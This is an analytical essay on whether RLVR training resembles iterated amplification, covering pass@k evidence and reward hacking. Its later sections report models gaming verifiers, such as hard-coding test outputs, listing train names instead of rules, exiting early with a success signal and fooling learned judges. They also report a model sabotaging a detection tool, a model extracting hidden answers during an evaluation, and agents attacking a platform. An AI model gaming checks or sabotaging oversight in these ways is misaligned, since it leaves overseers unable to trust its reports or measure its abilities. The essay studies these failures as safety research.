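If the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time, β = 0.23 multiplies the weight of the correct responses by about 77 and raises the success rate to 90%. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000 and the success rate is above 99.9%.

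As β approaches zero, the failing responses disappear from the target, leaving the reference model conditioned on passing. Dymetman (2026) calls this the filtered model in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. In his example, a model gives five responses with probabilities of 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%, and only the first three pass. The filtered model gives those three 20%, 44% and 36%. The relative odds of the passing responses don't change, and Dymetman shows that no other policy that always passes is closer to the reference model in KL divergence.

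This target differs from the one in amplification. For the competition problem whose answer is 12, the filtered model is the old model with its failed attempts removed. On the transit question, the group might reach a recommendation that a single copy of X would rarely give, and X would learn to give it simply because the group did.

### How far the target moves

Christiano wanted amplification to have a moving target, as AlphaGo Zero did. R1-Zero's training has a version of this, because DeepSeek replaced the reference model every 400 steps. If training fully reached its target each time, n rounds would multiply the weight of a passing response by exp(n/β), the same as one round with the penalty divided by n. On any single problem, repetition therefore favors passing responses more strongly but doesn't change which responses pass. In amplification, another round can change the answer itself,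 because better copies of X give H better information.

The target in RLVR changes from one problem to another. Because a model uses the same weights for every problem, practice on easy algebra can lead to the first correct attempts at a hard problem, which the verifier can then reward. This is probably the closest RLVR comes to the growth in depth that amplification is supposed to produce.

RLVR can also have a fixed point. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyzes GRPO with a pass/fail reward and a reference model that stays the same. Because GRPO's updates depend on the current success rate, each round's success rate determines the next. With β = 1 and a reference model that succeeds 10% of the time, Mroueh's formula gives a success rate of 76% after one round, then 53%, then 45%, where it stays. He proves that the fixed point is always above the reference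 model's success rate, unless that rate is zero. His analysis assumes that each round finds the best possible policy, which doesn't happen in real training.

AlphaGo Zero's search also resembles reward optimization mathematically. In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020), Grill and colleagues show that its visit counts approximate the solution to a problem much like the one above. The search in effect maximizes the estimated value of moves, minus a penalty for departing from p. The penalty compares the two distributions in the opposite order from RLVR's. If the order were the same, the solution would have the same form as π*, with the search's own estimate of each move's value in place of the verifier's reward. The penalty weakens as the number of simulations grows, so a longer search relies more on its value estimates and less on p. When Grill and colleagues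 replaced the visit counts with the exact solution, the program played better, especially with few simulations, which suggests that their description captures much of what makes the search useful.

Little therefore remains of Christiano's contrast at the level of algorithms. AlphaGo Zero and RLVR both raise the probability of whatever scores well while limiting how far the policy moves, and both can be described as approaching a fixed point. The remaining difference is between a fixed check and H's judgment, and AlphaGo Zero uses a fixed check because its score is ultimately based on the rules of Go.

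### What the filter does to everything else

The filter may seem to preserve alignment. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the original model as a prior and the reward as evidence. On this view, training updates the model on its answer being good and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the original model was helpful and honest, the filtered model would seem likely to stay that way.

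The weakness in this argument is that keeping only responses that pass also favors any trait correlated with passing. Suppose an unwanted habit appears in 2% of responses, and those responses pass 50% of the time, compared with 10% for all responses. After filtering, the habit appears in 0.02 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 10% of responses, five times as often as before. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty limits how much the probability of exploiting the check can change, but it contains no information about which answers are correct.

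Real training also departs from the ideal target. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) follows other recent work in setting β to zero, which removes the explicit penalty. All policies that always pass then score the same, and the details of the optimizer determine which one training produces. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training early, and that PPO already limits the size of each step.

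Even with a penalty, a model may be unable to represent the filtered distribution. Dymetman tested this with three-symbol sequences, where a sequence passes if its first and last symbols match. His small model could see only the middle symbol when it chose the last one. As he weakened the penalty, the model came to produce a single sequence more than 99% of the time, although nine sequences pass. A language model is far more flexible, so this only illustrates how training may copy just a narrow part of what the verifier accepts.

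### Two candidates for the amplification step

In RLVR, more computation improves answers in two places, the chain of thought and the group of attempts that the verifier grades. The chain of thought fits Christiano's phrase "think longer" well. It also works on questions without an answer key, as an amplified system must. But RLVR does not distill the chain of thought, because training reinforces the steps along with the answer, and the trained model still has to reason step by step on every question.

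Training does distill the graded group. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) describes a similar loop, in which a fast "apprentice" network imitates a slower "expert". How quickly the apprentice learns depends on how much better the expert is and how closely the apprentice can match it. In RLVR, the expert is the model with its failures filtered out. This expert is far better than the apprentice on a problem the model solves 10% of the time, but there is no expert on a problem the model never solves, because every attempt is filtered out.

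But this expert cannot answer a new question. AlphaGo Zero can search from any position, and H can work with copies of X on any question, while the filter works only if the answer is already known. Majority voting over several attempts would avoid that requirement, but RLVR doesn't get its reward that way. The model does keep the benefit of the filter once the verifier is removed, since R1-Zero improved greatly on exam questions that it had to answer without help.

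| | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | Looking ahead 1,600 times per move | Several calls to X, directed by H | A long chain of thought, and several attempts per problem in training |
| What judges the result | A value network trained on game results | H | A verifier |
| What the model learns to produce | The search's move probabilities | The group's final answer | Whole responses that passed, including the reasoning |
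| Splitting the task | None; the search compares lines of play | H chooses the subquestions | Only where the model does it in its own reasoning |
| What moves the target | A better network improves the search | Better copies of X improve the group | New successes on harder problems |

RLVR therefore shares amplification's use of extra computation and, to some degree, its training target that changes as the model improves. It lacks H's judgment of the answers and H's choice of how to split the question, which were supposed to keep an amplified model aligned.

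### Whether RLVR teaches a model to think faster

One could argue that RLVR does contain a distillation step, because a trained model can reach results sooner than it could before training. Training clearly can reduce the number of attempts a model needs. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time needs 22 attempts to have a 90% chance of at least one success, and a verifier to pick out the correct answer. If training raises its success rate to 90%, it has about the same chance with one attempt and no verifier.

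The reply is less convincing about the length of the thinking. The filtered model keeps the relative odds of all passing responses, so training toward it does not favor short passing solutions over long ones. The change in average length depends on which responses pass. Suppose that 80% of a model's responses to a hard problem are short and pass 5% of the time, while the other 20% are long and pass 50% of the time. After filtering, about 71% of the responses are long. R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training, and its accuracy improved most on hard problems, which fits this pattern.

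A limit on response length creates some pressure to be brief, since a response that is cut off before stating an answer earns no reward. A model may also learn to abandon bad approaches earlier, and so solve more problems within the same number of tokens. Researchers could test this by comparing accuracy before and after training at a fixed response length. The rise in R1-Zero's exam score is not evidence of this, because its responses were getting longer at the same time.

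A model that thought more efficiently would still write out its reasoning. To reproduce the distillation step of iterated amplification, developers would have to remove the reasoning from the successful responses and train the model on only the questions and final answers.

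## Whether the training creates new ability or selects existing ability

A model that solves a problem in 2 of every 100 attempts can already solve it, in a sense. Training that raises its success rate to 50% makes the model far more useful, but doesn't enable it to solve any new problems. If RLVR only did this, the first round would bring a large improvement and later rounds less and less, because every round would draw on solutions the model could already find. Repeated rounds can keep improving the model only if they also enable it to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

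In terms of iterated amplification, the amplified system in RLVR is the model with many attempts and a verifier. If the trained model, given the same number of attempts and the same verifier, solves no more problems than the original, distillation has worked, but the next round starts with an amplified system no better than the last.

### How pass@k separates the two cases

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

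pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the base model solves a problem with probability p = 2% per attempt, its pass@256 is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 99.4%. Raising p to 50% therefore adds 48 points to pass@1 but less than one point to pass@256. If the base model instead solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, its pass@256 is about 0.3%, and raising p to 50% increases that to almost 100%. So a large gain at k = 1 with none at k = 256 points to selection, while a gain at both suggests that the model can now do something it practically could not do before.

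Researchers estimate pass@k by sampling n answers to a problem, counting the c correct ones, and calculating the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include a correct one, which is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). With 2 correct answers out of 10, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252 ≈ 78%. The average over a benchmark estimates the share of its problems the model can solve within k attempts.

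The result depends on the choice of k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with enough attempts it would solve every problem, as would random typing. "Cannot solve" therefore has to mean something like "does not solve in as many attempts as anyone would pay for".

### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1 with 8 billion, on six benchmarks ranging from school word problems to AIME. They varied the number of answers sampled per problem, k, up to 128 or 1,024 depending on the benchmark. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models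 overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. Programming and visual problems showed the same pattern.

In a more controlled run, the same group trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. They tested it on 821 other problems from the same collection and on the easier MATH500 benchmark. All scores are percentages.

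| Training steps | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Over the first 150 steps, pass@1 on the held-out problems more than doubles, while pass@256 barely changes. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rises another 3 points and pass@256 falls by more than 4. But the evidence that ability shrinks is less consistent than the evidence that it barely grows. Of the six reinforcement learning algorithms Yue and colleagues tried, three produced models with a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on the held-out problems, and all six did on MATH500, where the base model left little room for improvement.

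Other checks gave similar results. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. The base model also assigned the trained model's responses about as high a probability as its own most typical responses. The probability test covered only two problems, and it averaged over every token, so it could miss one surprising step in a long, otherwise routine solution.

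Distillation from a stronger model had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on R1's chains of thought had a much higher pass@k than its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues plotted. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues also report, in *RLVR vs. Distillation*, that distillation can improve both accuracy and pass@k. They argue that RLVR leaves pass@k flat because it raises accuracy on the easier questions while lowering it on the hardest ones.

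### "Real amplification"

The result led to a discussion in the LessWrong forum thread *does reinforcement learning really incentivize reasoning*. One commenter concluded that RLVR could not drive an iterated distillation and amplification loop because "it doesn't actually do real amplification", and that, if this was right, it was a reason to expect slower AI progress. The commenter soon added that the models tested were much smaller than those with the largest gains, such as DeepSeek-V3 when it became R1, and that some researchers claim the effect appears only above a certain size.

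A reply in the thread suggested that training like R1's might be "~pass@400 useful", meaning that it would not make a model reliable at a task the base model cannot do reliably even with about 400 attempts. On this view, AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, could improve without such a limit.

The commenter was right to ask whether the amplified system improves, since a better single attempt is not enough for a loop. But Yue's experiments test only one kind of amplification, repeated independent attempts at a whole problem. Nobody splits the problem up, so the experiments don't show whether a group directed by H would get further.

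Someone else in the thread objected that most tasks have no easy check, so what matters is being right on the first try or the first few. This is a good point about usefulness, since one excellent recommendation about the transit system among 256 helps only if somebody can tell which it is. But the worry about later rounds remains, because a more reliable model may still have nothing new to learn from.

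### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k counts an answer as correct however the model reached it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. A base model that guesses widely could therefore catch up with a trained model's score without being able to solve the problems.

Wen, Liu and colleagues therefore introduced CoT-Pass@K in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2026). This measure counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it on 17,000 mathematics problems. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model checked every chain of thought several times. The base model caught up on the ordinary measure, as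 in Yue's tests, but the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter one at every k up to 1,024 on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which the base model could not have memorized because the exam came out after its training data ended.

The stricter measure made little difference on other benchmarks. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model could find correct reasoning given enough attempts. Training did not improve results on Minerva, perhaps because that benchmark has many physics problems and free-form answers, while the training problems were mathematical and had whole-number answers.

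Yue's group anticipated the objection about guessing and removed the AIME 2024 problems that the 7-billion-parameter base model could occasionally answer without any working. On the remaining 18 of the 30 problems, the base model still caught up with the trained model. The group also read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest problems in this set. The base model had at least one sound chain for 5 of the 6 problems they could judge, and the trained model for 4 of 6. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that guessing doesn't fully explain the base model's correct answers.

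The newer study's use of an automatic judge adds uncertainty because, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, the trained model may simply have learned to write chains in which this judge finds no errors. They inspected some cases by hand and agreed with the errors it found, but a gap that depends on one small judge is weaker evidence than a gap on problems that can't be solved by luck.

Programming comes closer to that, since a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. Wen's group found that AceReason-Nemotron, a 7-billion-parameter model, beat its starting model on most versions of the LiveCodeBench benchmark at values of k up to 1,024. A second trained model, Skywork-OR1, beat its starting model at large k only on medium and hard problems. Yue's group had found the opposite pattern on code with two other trained models. Guessing cannot explain this disagreement, so the result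 seems to depend on the starting model and how it is trained.

Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose correct chains lead to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed chains 20% of the time. Correct chains then earn more than the group's average reward and flawed ones less, so GRPO makes correct chains more common. The argument assumes that the model's reasoning already influences its answers, and it doesn't show that the improvement carries over to new problems. The effect also stops once every answer in a group is right. After about 400 steps, most of the training problems had reached that point, yet on the median problem about 30% of the chains behind correct answers still contained errors.

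### New solutions and lost ones

A model that learned to solve ten new problems and lost the ability to solve fifteen old ones would show only a small decline in its benchmark average. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, looked for such gains and losses by training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math with 8 attempts per problem and tracking the problems that the base model had failed 256 times out of 256. Some became solvable early in training, but as training went on, a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable.

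A few of the apparent gains could be luck, since a model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. Luck is a less likely explanation for the results of a second experiment. Training only on problems with no success in 8 attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, while training only on problems with more successes tended to lower it.

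A single success in 8 attempts suggests a success rate of about one in eight, which by the formula for pass@k puts pass@256 at practically 100%. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on the solutions it already favors. Most of the training in ordinary RLVR goes to such problems. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

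Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt in the group fails. Chen and colleagues instead give each failed attempt a reward of −1, so training makes those attempts less likely and shifts probability toward others. Their training method builds on this and concentrates on problems the model rarely or never solves. It raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems on the 30-problem exam, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. On the other three benchmarks, the method only matched the base model at k = 256 or beat it by less than half a percentage point.

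So RLVR can probably extend what a model is able to solve, but with the usual recipe the model loses more solvable problems than it gains. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *The Invisible Leash?*, where more questions lost a verified solution than gained one across their benchmarks. When Yue's group raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its answers varied as much as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but was still lower than the base model's.

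The losses matter for any system that relies on repeated attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that extra attempts help most on problems a model solves sometimes but not reliably, which are the ones training tends to lose. It recommends treating three jobs separately: keeping rare solutions, making reliable ones more reliable, and finding new ones. Its evidence comes from one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

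### Longer training and larger models

Yue's longest controlled run was short by industry standards. It lasted 450 steps with 1,024 attempts per step, or about 460,000 graded attempts, compared with some 5.3 million for R1-Zero. New solutions might need longer training to appear.

ProRL, a 2025 method for prolonged reinforcement learning, is the best-known attempt to test this. It keeps the policy close to a reference model and periodically resets the reference, much as DeepSeek did. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes ProRL's main result as finding solutions that sampling from the base model does not reach, with the largest gains where that model did badly at first. But Wen and colleagues note that the ProRL researchers acknowledged a loss in pass@k. The starting model had 1.5 billion parameters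 and had already learned from R1's outputs, so the run can't show what long training would add to an ordinary base model.

Tu and colleagues take neither side fully, and argue that many reported gains have not been tested fairly. Comparisons often give the trained model more attempts than the base model, or report an average over many samples for one and a single score for the other. When they re-ran published models under standard conditions, scores on AIME 2024 differed from the published ones by 7.9 points for one model and 6.1 for another, although some of the difference comes from using a different measure. They also point to test questions that leaked into training data, and to models that learn to attempt questions they would previously have left unanswered. On one set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered and R1 only 81. They conclude that RLVR works, but that claims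 about better reasoning should stay provisional until researchers control for these problems.

Chen and colleagues found that the base model scored higher on every benchmark when they counted a correct boxed answer anywhere in its response. Part of what looks like better reasoning after a short training run may therefore be a habit of putting the answer where the verifier checks for it.

*LUMOS* (2026) reports a result that conflicts with the LessWrong commenter's caveat about model size. A 7-billion-parameter model trained by RLVR scored 74.3% on unseen school mathematics problems, compared with 17.8% for one trained by supervised fine-tuning. RLVR's advantage was much smaller at 32 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that RLVR builds real ability in small models and mostly makes sampling more efficient in large ones. This evidence is indirect, because the comparison is with fine-tuning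 rather than the base model's best result over many attempts, and because school problems leave a larger model less to learn.

The controlled pass@k comparisons described here cover models only up to 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1's size, so the commenter's caveat still applies. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the debate unresolved. It finds most support for the view that training mainly selects existing ability on problems the base model already solves, but may create new ability on problems near the limit of what the model can do.

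### Reliable steps and long chains

Selection and new ability are also harder to tell apart than pass@k suggests, because solving a problem usually takes many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a "multiplicative barrier", in which the chance of getting every step right falls exponentially with the number of steps.

Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a million attempts, and its pass@256 is about 0.02%. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will complete all 20 steps 36% of the time. The training has only made correct steps more frequent, and the model could already produce those, but it now often reaches a full solution that sampling the base model would almost never have found.

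This lets the loop progress from short problems to longer ones. Progress is limited, because the loop can't reinforce a step that the model never gets right, and there is little left to gain once every step is nearly certain. The limit could still be far above what the base model achieves in 256 attempts. In Yue's runs, this effect was too weak to raise pass@256 much, perhaps because the runs were too short or because the model lacked the steps it needed.

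### What either answer would imply for amplification

Amplification also starts from what the model can already do, since H's subquestions help only if the copies of X can answer them. If relying on existing ability ruled out progress, both amplification and RLVR would fail. Amplification is supposed to work because H combines the answers into a recommendation that a single copy would not reach in any realistic number of attempts. The arithmetic of long chains supports this in principle, if each answer is reliable and H chooses the right subquestions.

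If RLVR mostly selects existing ability, its success is good evidence for distillation but little evidence that repeating the loop can keep improving the model. It would not be evidence against amplification, since RLVR has no H to split the questions. The falling pass@256 scores would still be a warning, because a distillation step that narrows the model leaves the next amplification step fewer abilities to use. Someone who measured only the quality of single answers would not notice this loss.

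If RLVR does create new ability, there is one less reason to expect amplification to stall. But RLVR rewards a new solution, however strange it looks, because it passes the verifier's check. In amplification, H would have to recognize a good transit plan of a kind that neither H nor X had thought of before, with no answer to compare it with.

The distillation results may be more relevant to amplification than either answer. Small models trained on R1's outputs solved problems that their base models could not solve in hundreds of attempts. Wen's group also found that chains of thought from later stages of RLVR were better training data than earlier ones, and that fine-tuning the base model on the final model's chains nearly reproduced the final model's performance. But R1 is far larger than its students, while the teacher in amplification is H working with copies of the student. These experiments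 don't show whether H and the copies would have enough knowledge that the student lacks.

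## Reward hacking when the checker is imperfect

A model can get an answer accepted without solving the problem in ways other than a lucky guess. For instance, it might write a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. A verifier is a proxy, and Christiano proposed amplification partly to avoid training models on proxies.

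*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors, many of which found models doing something close to tricking a compiler or a proof checker. Many accounts nevertheless treat reward hacking as a problem that RLVR avoids. In *Lecture 5* of his course on training language models, Lambert attributes RLVR's success partly to the clear rewards in mathematics and code, "avoiding the reward hacking problems of RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model trained on people's ratings supplies the reward). According to Gupta and Joshi, a survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal goes further and presents RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking, on the grounds that a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

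The claim holds up best for the kind of checking used in R1-Zero's mathematics training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three common programs that compare a mathematical answer with a stored one. When these programs accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time. Their usual mistake was to reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, as they did with about 22% of the correct answers on one difficult dataset.

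Other verifiers leave more room for exploits. Software tests cover only some of the inputs a program might receive. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, an automated attacker looked for wrong bug fixes that would still pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software projects. It found one for 28.5% of the tasks it tried. A proof checker guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, which may be a mistranslation of the original problem. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that verifiers have bugs like any other software, such as taking the first number in a response as the final answer or treating printed text as evidence that a program works. It recommends attacking a verifier with wrong answers before training begins.

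### How training spreads an exploit

RLVR makes any response that passes the checker more likely, even if it passes by an exploit. Suppose a model solves a programming problem honestly in 5% of its attempts and passes by exploiting the tests in another 1%. Exploits then make up one in six (17%) of the responses that training reinforces. On a harder problem, honest solutions might fall to 0.1% of attempts while exploits stay at 1%, because the tests are no harder to fool. Exploits would then make up 91% of the passing responses.

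GRPO compares attempts within a group, which makes this worse for hard problems. With 16 attempts per group, as in R1-Zero's training, about 15% of groups on the harder problem contain an exploit and only 1.6% contain an honest solution. The model's first reward on that problem will probably come from cheating, and GRPO gives a rare success a large advantage.

If training reached its ideal target, the relative odds of passing responses would not change, and the 17% on the easier problem would stay the same. In practice, an exploit can spread faster than an honest method, because a trick that passes the tests without solving the problem may work on every problem with the same kind of tests, while the solution to one programming problem may help little with the next. If training on other problems raised the exploit from 1% to 10% of attempts and left honest solutions at 5%, exploits would make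 up two thirds of the passing responses.

Developers cannot detect reward hacking from the rewards alone, because an exploit and a genuine solution both earn a reward of 1. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows that even the complete record of a training run gives no advantage in detecting wrong answers that the verifier accepted. To identify those answers, developers need information from outside the training loop.

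### Random mistakes and exploitable ones

A verifier's error rate is a poor guide to how much harm its errors will do. Let ρ₊ be the chance that it accepts a wrong answer and ρ₋ the chance that it rejects a right one. If the errors are random, a wrong answer earns ρ₊ on average and a right one earns 1 − ρ₋. The difference between them is

J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so the learning signal depends on J, the rate at which the verifier accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones has J = 0.7, and the model still learns in the right direction, only more slowly. Learning stops when J is zero, and when J is negative, training favors wrong answers.

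Models can tolerate a surprising amount of random error in the rewards. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarize, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. It still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

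Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more harmful. In a study covered by the same survey, Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with verifiers that wrongly accepted any response containing a trigger phrase. Accuracy ended at 0.6% when the trigger was "python", compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. It levelled off at 64.3% when the trigger was the opener "Certainly". The models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, presumably because trying to solve the problems earned about as much reward. The damage depended on how often a model produced the trigger before training and how much extra reward the trigger brought.

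A verifier with a very low error rate can still ruin a model if one of the verifier's errors is easy to find and trigger reliably. A verifier that looked safe with a weak model may also fail with a stronger one that can find how to trigger such an error.

### Shortcuts in reasoning models

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) measured exploitation with logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and the direction each train goes, east or west. The model must give a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A simple verifier applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks whether the directions match. A model can pass this check by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule.

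To catch this, Helff and colleagues built a stricter verifier that renames all the trains and cars before checking. A real rule still works, because the red car is still red, but a list of names fails. They counted a response as a shortcut if it passed the simple check and failed the strict one.

Together, the models tested took the shortcut 40 times on the ten easier levels and 458 times on the ten harder ones. This is expected from the arithmetic above, since real solutions become rarer on hard puzzles while listing names stays easy. GPT-5 nano, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5 models in the test, took the shortcut on 184 of the 250 puzzles in the hardest tier and found a real rule for only 3% of them. The full GPT-5 took it on 4 puzzles out of 1,000. Some of the shortcuts were disguised as rules, for example that a train goes east if it has this particular car, or that one, and so on through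 the list.

Thinking longer also led to more shortcuts. GPT-5 mini took none at its low effort setting, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. The same increase in effort also raised its honest accuracy on the hardest puzzles from 8% to 44%. The amplification step relies on extra computation giving better answers, but here some of the improvement was only in passing the check.

Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in models trained without RLVR and describe the behavior as specific to RLVR. Their comparison of finished models only partly supports this. Two of the three OLMo models, which are open and known to have been trained with RLVR, also took no shortcuts, and Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models. The OLMo results do give some evidence that training is the cause, since OLMo-3 with 32 billion parameters took no shortcuts, while OLMo-3.1, which had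 the same kind of training for longer, took 13.

Their controlled experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the simple verifier and one with the strict verifier. When they trained with the simple verifier, the model's scores under both verifiers rose together until about step 250, when the strict score stopped rising and the simple score kept climbing. By the end, the scores were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. When they trained with the strict verifier, the scores stayed together throughout. The choice of verifier therefore caused the shortcuts, at least for a model of this size on this type of puzzle.

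The strict verifier worked because the researchers could say exactly what separates a rule from a list. The transit question allows no such test.

### When cheating spreads to other behavior

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which examined whether a model that learns to cheat on tests also misbehaves in other ways. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in extra training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew could be exploited. One exploit was to end the program with a success signal before any test could fail.

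The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training never rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious characters in test scenarios, and pretended to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for a tool to help detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool about 12% of the time. Standard safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent on longer tasks.

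Three measures reduced the spread from cheating to other misbehavior: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting. With the third measure, called inoculation prompting, the model still cheated almost all the time, but the other misbehavior fell by 75 to 90%.

The success of inoculation prompting suggests that the harm came as much from how the model interpreted the cheating as from the cheating itself. A model that cheats when it has reason to think its developers would object may learn, more generally, to act against what they want, which it would not learn from cheating with permission. This is an interpretation, and the researchers set up the experiment to make cheating likely, so the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect.

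For iterated amplification, this study is the most direct evidence so far on whether a training loop can damage alignment. A flaw in the reward for one kind of task changed the model's behavior on others, and the tests it was passing could not have detected the change. Christiano's requirement that each step preserve alignment therefore cannot be checked one task at a time. The study is also somewhat encouraging, because two of the three remedies worked without fixing the faulty check. They changed what the model learned from that check or from its safety training.

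### When cheating changes what a test measures

Cheating also makes it harder to tell how capable a model is. In June, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores the attempts in which it caught the model cheating.

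| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, and 270 hours is far beyond the range its tasks can measure. The model had the highest rate of detected cheating among the public models METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR adds that prompts and the wording of task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the result cannot show that RLVR taught the model to cheat.

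OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less at stealing the answers.

Anyone running an amplification loop needs to know whether each round improved the system. Passing more tests is weak evidence of improvement if the same model can score either 11 hours or over 270 hours on a test, depending on what counts as success.

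### Learned judges as targets

All this supports the premise behind amplification, that training a model hard on a proxy goes wrong where the proxy and the goal differ. It does not show that amplification would do better, because a model under training could also learn to exploit the judgment of H and the copies of X. The closest evidence on this risk comes from experiments in which a language model acts as the judge.

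Direct comparisons suggest that DeepSeek was right to worry about models exploiting such judges, though the risk depends on the judge. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 10.4% of right ones. A language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones.

Huang and colleagues trained a model using a rule-based checker, and consulted a language model only when the rules rejected an answer. With a small reasoning model as the judge, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks reached 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for rules alone. They then fine-tuned the judge to be more accurate, and it did recognize correct answers better in tests before it was used in training. But after about 450 training steps, the model being trained began to give answers that the judge wrongly accepted, such as a single symbol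 like an opening brace or a long run of gibberish, and the reward rose sharply while real accuracy fell.

The most robust judge that Huang and colleagues tested gave its verdict without writing any reasoning first. During training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of those from a much stronger model that they used as a reference. They suggest that a judge's written reasoning gives the model being trained more to manipulate, since a misleading phrase can steer the reasoning toward approval. That is a concern for amplification, in which the overseer reaches its verdict through a long series of written questions and answers.

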